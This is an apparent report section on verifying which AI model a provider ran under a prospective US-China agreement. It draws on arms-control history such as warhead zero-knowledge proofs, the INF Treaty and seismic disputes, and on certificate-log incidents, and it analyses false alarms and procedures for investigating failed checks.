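Arms control has produced several instruments for hosts and inspectors who distrust each other.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has cameras in nuclear plants around the world. Each camera signs its pictures inside a sealed housing, so the plant's operator can't substitute old pictures.

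During the Cold War, American researchers worked on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Each side would place earthquake sensors on the other's territory. The host wanted to read everything the sensors sent, and the inspector wanted to know that the host had not changed it. A digital signature on readable data satisfies both. But Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, showed that the signature could carry a secret message, because in some schemes the signer chooses a random number for each signature and can hide the message in that choice. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for AI traffic that deals with the same weakness in internet packets.

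New verification tools sometimes help make an agreement possible. Harack and colleagues give the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which became realistic partly because of new ways to verify missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk and could X-ray the canisters that left it. They needed to determine whether a canister held the permitted missile, which is similar to determining whether the permitted AI model ran.

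Even an X-ray image of a warhead would reveal too much. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments whose information barrier, like CIVET's, showed inspectors only whether a warhead passed. They built prototypes but never used them under an agreement.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical zero-knowledge proof that lets inspectors check whether a warhead matches a reference warhead without measuring anything secret. Suppose that 600 neutrons pass through a certain point of a real warhead. The host secretly preloads the detector for that point with a count of 400, so it ends at 1,000. The host prepares every other detector to reach 1,000 too, so the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape.

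If the tested object is a fake that lets 700 neutrons through, the detector shows 1,100. The host could hide this by loading the detector with only 300, but it has to prepare two sets of detectors before the inspectors decide which set goes with which object. Half the time, the detector with 300 is behind the reference warhead and shows 900. Each time the test is repeated, the cheating becomes less likely to go undetected. Researchers at Princeton later demonstrated the idea with metal cubes in place of warheads.

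The reasoning behind warhead verification applies to AI almost unchanged. The prover commits first, the verifier then makes a random choice, and the check reveals only whether the two items match. Both also need a genuine reference, because two fakes would match each other. Warhead inspectors could choose the reference at random from missiles on duty. Recomputing answers that real users received would serve the same purpose for an AI model.

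An AI model is easier to verify than a warhead in one respect, because a hash would expose a single altered weight, whereas neutron counts vary by chance and might let a slightly altered object pass. A model is harder to verify in most other respects. A state needs large plants to make the material for a warhead, but it can copy a model's weights in minutes. A warhead stays the same for years, while a company may change its model every few weeks. Inspectors can build a neutron detector from parts simple enough for both sides to examine, but recomputing a large model takes chips that neither side can fully check. Warhead inspection is therefore a good guide to how rivals might compare two models, but it would help them little in finding every copy.

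### Where diplomacy stands

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI safety, but have not agreed on any way to check each other. The talks go back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no parallel statement. It predicts that concerns over access, verification and relative advantage will make the talks fragile.

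In September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The statements put the next exchange in or by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported few other details.

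Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the channel and dialogue have no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. EconoTimes reported in mid-November, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

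The Shenzhen understanding is even less detailed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent mentioned "other safeguards" only in general terms. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It resembles the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

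On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". According to his office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It is the only one of these three initiatives whose outline has a place for verification, because it includes independent checks. States would still have to negotiate who does the checking and what the checkers may see.

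The incident channel would be the easiest place to start. Each alert could include the commitment of the model involved and a dated log root, which would take almost no effort and reveal no weights or conversations. The recipient could file them and ask for more only if the incident proved serious. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, would bring in technical officials and company representatives and add consultation and review after an incident, giving both sides a setting in which to examine the evidence.

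### A joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026, four days after Bessent's remarks, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, Jeffrey Ding, Sören Mindermann and Wang Dong. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and argues that verification would let them cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders.

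Shih and colleagues start by turning a broad goal into claims that somebody can check. An inspector cannot measure a goal such as "prevent the misuse of AI", but can check whether only registered versions answered requests in June. They then discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they regard as complementary. The methods for checking a model version would fit this division fairly well, with an auditor's visit to the company under oversight, a zero-knowledge proof under proofs and a network tap under infrastructure.

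The paper proposes modest next steps: research and development that both countries can trust, more testing, and work with public authorities and industry to find arrangements both sides could accept. It describes some of the mechanisms as much less mature than others, and presents the work as preparation for more capable AI that may need more ambitious measures. It does not commit either government. Its value lies partly in who wrote it, because Beijing would be as suspicious of a method designed only by Americans as it would be of an American chip.

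Some Chinese experts already ask for this kind of evidence, at least from American companies. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong describes Anthropic's cautious release of its Mythos model as partly a claim to the moral high ground.

### Whether verification or political will comes first

Advocates of starting work on verification now point out that it takes longer to develop than a political opening may last. Harack and colleagues think it would take a few years of intense work before compliance with rules for data centres could be checked. Scher and Thiergart list projects that have to begin early, such as data centres that both sides trust, and estimate that one kind of secure device for existing chips would take up to two years to design and test. Panda recommends preparing the technical work even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes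 an exchange between verification experts. IFP, an American think tank, proposes using the official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

Verification may also change what governments want. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. Two governments may both prefer a mutual limit to a race and still race, because neither can see whether the other is keeping to the limit. With good enough evidence, each could keep to the limit without having to trust the other.

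Others think this gets the order wrong. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Better verification tools would not remove that conflict. Bessent, for example, defended the Shenzhen understanding while insisting that American companies keep their lead and that the government limit China's access to chips.

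The treaty banning nuclear tests supports this view. States adopted it in 1996 and built a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected every nuclear test that North Korea announced. The treaty is still not in force because the United States, China and several other states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Scher and Thiergart's argument about physical access also supports this view, since two determined governments could begin with inspectors and cameras while they wait for better tools.

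Companies have their own reasons to improve model signing, attestation and proofs, so these tools will get better and cheaper even if states delay an agreement. But companies have little reason to build a data centre that both the United States and China trust, or network taps that neither can misuse, so this work will probably not happen unless governments or charities fund it in advance.

A third group worries that the transparency that shows a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the central political challenge for some agreements. In 1999, American officials told reporters that US spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams looking for weapons in Iraq. A state that lets foreign equipment near its model weights has to expect a similar attempt at spying.

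Iraq is also the standard example of false reassurance from inspections. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited. Their measurements were accurate but covered only the material Iraq had declared. Valid proofs from every declared data centre could mislead governments in the same way.

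After Iraq, the IAEA sought broader rights, and since 1997 states have been able to accept a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. An AI agreement would need a similar right, but it would be harder to use, because inspectors looking for a few hidden servers would need some reason to choose one office building over another.

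## What to do when a check fails

In June 2021, Yeti 2022, a public log of website certificates, stopped matching its signed root. The faulty hash differed from the correct one in a single bit, which suggests the cause was not tampering, since changing an entry would have changed about half the bits. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) gives a hardware error or a cosmic ray as the likely cause.

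When a check on Heron's evidence fails, the verifier usually learns only that two values differ, not whether Heron was unlucky, careless or dishonest.

### Narrowing down the cause

The verifier can start with the pattern: which machines produced the failures, when they began, and what the affected answers have in common.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
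| Hardware fault | Failures on one machine | The same computation passes on another machine |
| Software update | Many failures starting at the same moment | The failures stop when Heron restores the old version |
| Rounding difference | Failures in particular types of calculation | A rerun with the original settings gives the same result |
| Expired or revoked key | Attestations fail but recomputed answers match | The certificate's dates or the chip maker's list of revoked keys |
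| Lost record | The log has a hash but Heron has no text to go with it | Someone else's copy matches the hash |
| Deliberate substitution | Failures concentrated among certain users, topics or busy hours | The answer matches a different model |

An independent copy of a log can quickly show which records are damaged. In March 2022, the operator of another certificate log found 3,483 entries that seemed out of order. A comparison with Google's copy showed that 370 were corrupt, and the operator retrieved the correct data for all of them within half an hour, according to the incident report *Oak 2022* (2022).

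Rounding differences are harder to tell from cheating. Song found that a default setting in PyTorch, a common program for running models, made many honest calculations exceed the permitted error, by up to 31 times in one small model and 39 times in another. Song's simulated cheats typically exceeded it by about 50 to 42,000 times, so the worst honest errors were nearly as large as those from the mildest cheats. Where the errors occurred was more informative, because the setting affected only prompt processing, whereas 4-bit weights spoiled every matrix multiplication that used them. Heron could also change the setting and run the request again.

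To confirm a substitution, the verifier can recompute the failed answer with other models that Heron owns, such as the 4-bit copy. A match shows which model answered, but not whether the switch was deliberate, because a mistake in the routing software could also send requests to the wrong model. An accident is less plausible if the failures occur only in one country or on one political topic.

### How many false alarms to expect

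Song's test of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks produced no false alarms, but the true rate could still be above zero. The sampling formula gives the highest failure rate f that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

```
(1 - f)^1,846,272 = 0.05
f = about 3 / 1,846,272 = 1.6 per million blocks

315 samples × 1.6 per million   = 0.05% of honest proofs
1,000 proofs a day × 0.05%      = one false alarm every two days
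```

This simplifies by treating each of the 315 samples in a proof as one independent block. A third of the samples check how the software chose a token, and each of the others can involve several blocks.

The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, and the real rate may be far lower. Song argues that an honest provider's proofs never fail on rounding if its hardware and software stay within the committed error limits. Song wants fewer than roughly one honest proof in a million to fail. Showing this by testing alone would take about 940 million blocks without a failure, some 500 times as many as Song tested.

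### What a single failure means

The meaning of a failure also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 1% of providers cheat and each of them replaces 1% of its answers, so that one answer in 10,000 comes from the wrong model. Suppose also that the check catches all of these and that 0.05% of honest answers fail. In a million checks, about 100 failures will come from substitution and 500 from innocent causes. By Bayes' rule,

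```
P(substitution, given a failure) = 100 / (100 + 500) = 17%
```

A verifier that accused a provider after every failed proof would be wrong five times out of six. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Answers from the wrong model | With 0.05% false alarms | With one false alarm per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 91% |

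Nobody knows how often real providers substitute models, and rival states would be unlikely to agree on an estimate for each other. Reducing false alarms is therefore more useful than debating how likely cheating is.

Running more checks also helps. In another 1,000 checks, an honest provider with the 0.05% failure rate would average 0.5 failures, and a provider that replaces 1% of its answers would average 10.5. If the verifier investigates at four failures, the honest provider has a 0.2% chance of being investigated and the dishonest one has a 0.7% chance of avoiding investigation. But a provider that replaces only 0.1% of its answers would avoid investigation 93% of the time, so the verifier would need a much larger sample to detect it reliably.

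These figures assume that innocent failures are independent, but one wrong setting can cause hundreds of them. A large number of failures therefore rules out chance but not an honest mistake.

### The attribution problem

The attribution problem, as Cankaya calls it, is the difficulty of telling a fault from a violation. A state risks little by cheating if it can pass off every failure as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if its rival treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

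Deterrence also requires more checks when the cause of a failure is in doubt. If a 10% detection rate would normally deter a state, but investigators can attribute only half of the violations they detect, the detection rate has to rise to 20%. When 0.1% of answers break the rules, reaching 20% takes 224 random checks, compared with 106 for 10%.

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a procedure that gradually increases disclosure until it ends in a finding of error or malice. The MIRI paper does not specify the investigation, which is partly a political matter. One version could have five steps:

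1. **Repeat the check.** Heron repeats the computation on another machine, using the record it originally committed to. Both results stay on file, since otherwise Heron could keep trying until a check passed.
2. **Widen the sample.** The verifier draws more answers from the same machines, hours and region. The two sides have already agreed how many failures will lead to the next step.
3. **Disclose more under seal.** Heron shows its maintenance records, routing rules and the failed answers to experts who must keep them secret. Rival states could use the isolated room in the MIRI design.
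4. **Inspect on site.** Inspectors hash the weights in use, examine the cables and take suspect parts to a laboratory.
5. **Refer the case to a joint body.** Technical staff from both sides report which facts they agree on, and officials decide what to do.

Most faults should end at the first or second step, before Heron has to reveal anything sensitive.

### Deadlines, refusals and consequences

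The parties should set deadlines before any check fails, perhaps a day for the repeat, a week for the larger sample and a month for disclosure under seal. The first failure should also suspend the deletion of related records. Otherwise, Heron could stall until its storage period ended and the records were deleted.

The two sides also have to decide how to treat a refusal. A state may have good reasons to keep inspectors away from a military customer's data, so a refusal does not prove cheating. But if refusing has no consequences, every cheat will refuse. As a reasonable compromise, Heron could offer other evidence before the deadline, and the check would count as failed if it offered none. After repeated refusals, the other side could suspend some of its own obligations.

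Another rule should stop providers from relabelling failed checks as outages. Song would let a provider declare an outage when a server crashes, but not when one customer's proof fails because of rounding. After a rounding failure, the provider would have to disclose the incident and then fix or withdraw the configuration. Song's main reason is that such failures can leak information about the model, but the rule would also make it harder to hide an awkward result among routine outages.

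Some consequences don't require anyone to assign blame. A single flipped bit altered a hash in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, and the log was beyond repair because its operator would have had to find data that produced the altered hash. Chrome therefore stopped relying on the log (O'Brien, 2021, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*). An AI agreement could likewise require a machine to be taken out of service until it passes its checks, without anyone having to decide whether someone meant to cheat.

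### How treaty commissions handled ambiguous evidence

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss suspected violations of their first agreements on nuclear arms. It met in private and could not impose a ruling. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes the State Department's account of the commission's cases.

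In 1973 the United States noticed new silos at Soviet missile sites, which would have broken the agreement if they were meant for missiles. The Soviets said they were launch-control posts. More intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the case in 1977.

Other cases ended without agreement on who had been right. The United States suspected the Soviets of testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles. The Soviets denied it, but the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained about large shelters over American silos. The United States said the shelters only protected the silos from the weather, but made them almost 50% smaller and stopped using them in 1979.

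Early disclosure helped too. In 1976, before the Americans had raised the matter, the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed to delay sea trials of new missile submarines until they had finished, and they kept that agreement. The account is one-sided, and the US government published it while asking the Senate to approve another treaty, but it shows that a body without power to issue rulings could settle technical disputes.

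Two later cases were more serious. In the early 1980s, the United States found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from the border, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow early-warning radars. The Soviets said it tracked objects in space. In 1987 they let three members of Congress visit. The visitors doubted this explanation but also doubted that the radar could guide missile defences. In 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle it. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, attribute this decision to strong evidence and the Soviet leadership's wish for further arms treaties.

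The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile ended the INF Treaty in August 2019, without the United States and Russia ever agreeing on the basic facts. The United States raised its concerns in 2013 but did not identify the missile until late 2017. Its accusation depended on the missiles tested from fixed and mobile launchers being the same, but it never gave Russia the evidence for this. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its commission did not meet about the case until late 2016.

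A dispute about a declared data centre could start from shared evidence, because both sides would hold the same hashes and see the same failed check. A suspicion about a hidden data centre would probably come from intelligence that the accuser did not want to share, as in the missile case. Each side should therefore have to state what it suspects and show enough evidence for the other to answer.

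Even when two states agree on the facts, they also need the will to settle the dispute. Podvig and Woolf conclude that political commitment to arms control mattered most. In 2007 Russia tested a missile with several warheads that was essentially identical to an existing single-warhead type, and the test could have counted as a violation. The United States chose not to challenge it, and the two sides agreed to tell the missiles apart by a red box on the container.

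### Two seismic events

A seismic signal is more like a failed check, because it is a measurement that can have several causes. On 16 August 1997, monitoring stations detected a small event near Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The first analysis suggested that the event could have happened on land and that its signals resembled an explosion's, according to NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997). American suspicions became public later that month.

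Smith (1997) reported in *U.S. Formally Drops Claim Of Possible Nuclear Blast* that the CIA had the wrong location for a seismic event near Russia's Novaya Zemlya test site on 16 August 1997. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* used records from two stations to place the event under the sea, over 100 kilometres from the test site. The United States still took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, Richards and Kim (1997) praised the monitoring systems but thought American agencies could have done better.

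*US Accepts 'Seismic Event' Was Not Russian Test*, in Disarmament Diplomacy, reports the official verdict that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear. Experts could not tell from the seismic data whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion, but the dispute ended because the event's location was enough to settle the question that mattered for the treaty.

In a more recent dispute, still unresolved, the United States accused China in February 2026 of a secret nuclear test near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. China denied it. CTBTO (2026), which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, said its stations had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart that day. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far smaller, so their cause could not be determined from its data.

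More evidence did not help much. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Norwegian research foundation NORSAR found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. The treaty has further ways to examine disputed claims, but states can't use them until it enters into force. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if governments left its inspection rules for later, and some violations could also be too small to distinguish from ordinary faults.

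### When a regulator can demand an answer

The attribution problem is easier for a regulator with authority over Heron, such as the European Commission, because Heron risks a large fine if it refuses access to its model.

A regulator can also compare providers. If several companies using the same hardware and software have the same failures, a shared fault is more likely than a conspiracy. Two rival states can't easily make this comparison, because neither wants to reveal its other systems' faults.

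The rules can also put the burden of explaining a failure on the provider. Certificate authorities already work under such a rule. When public logs indicated that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, had issued two certificates with the same serial number, it had to revoke the certificate and publish an incident report. It may never have issued both, but it couldn't prove that. A regulator could similarly require Heron to correct its registry, repeat its safety tests and report publicly whenever it can't explain a failure. The regulator could then consider intent only when deciding on a fine.
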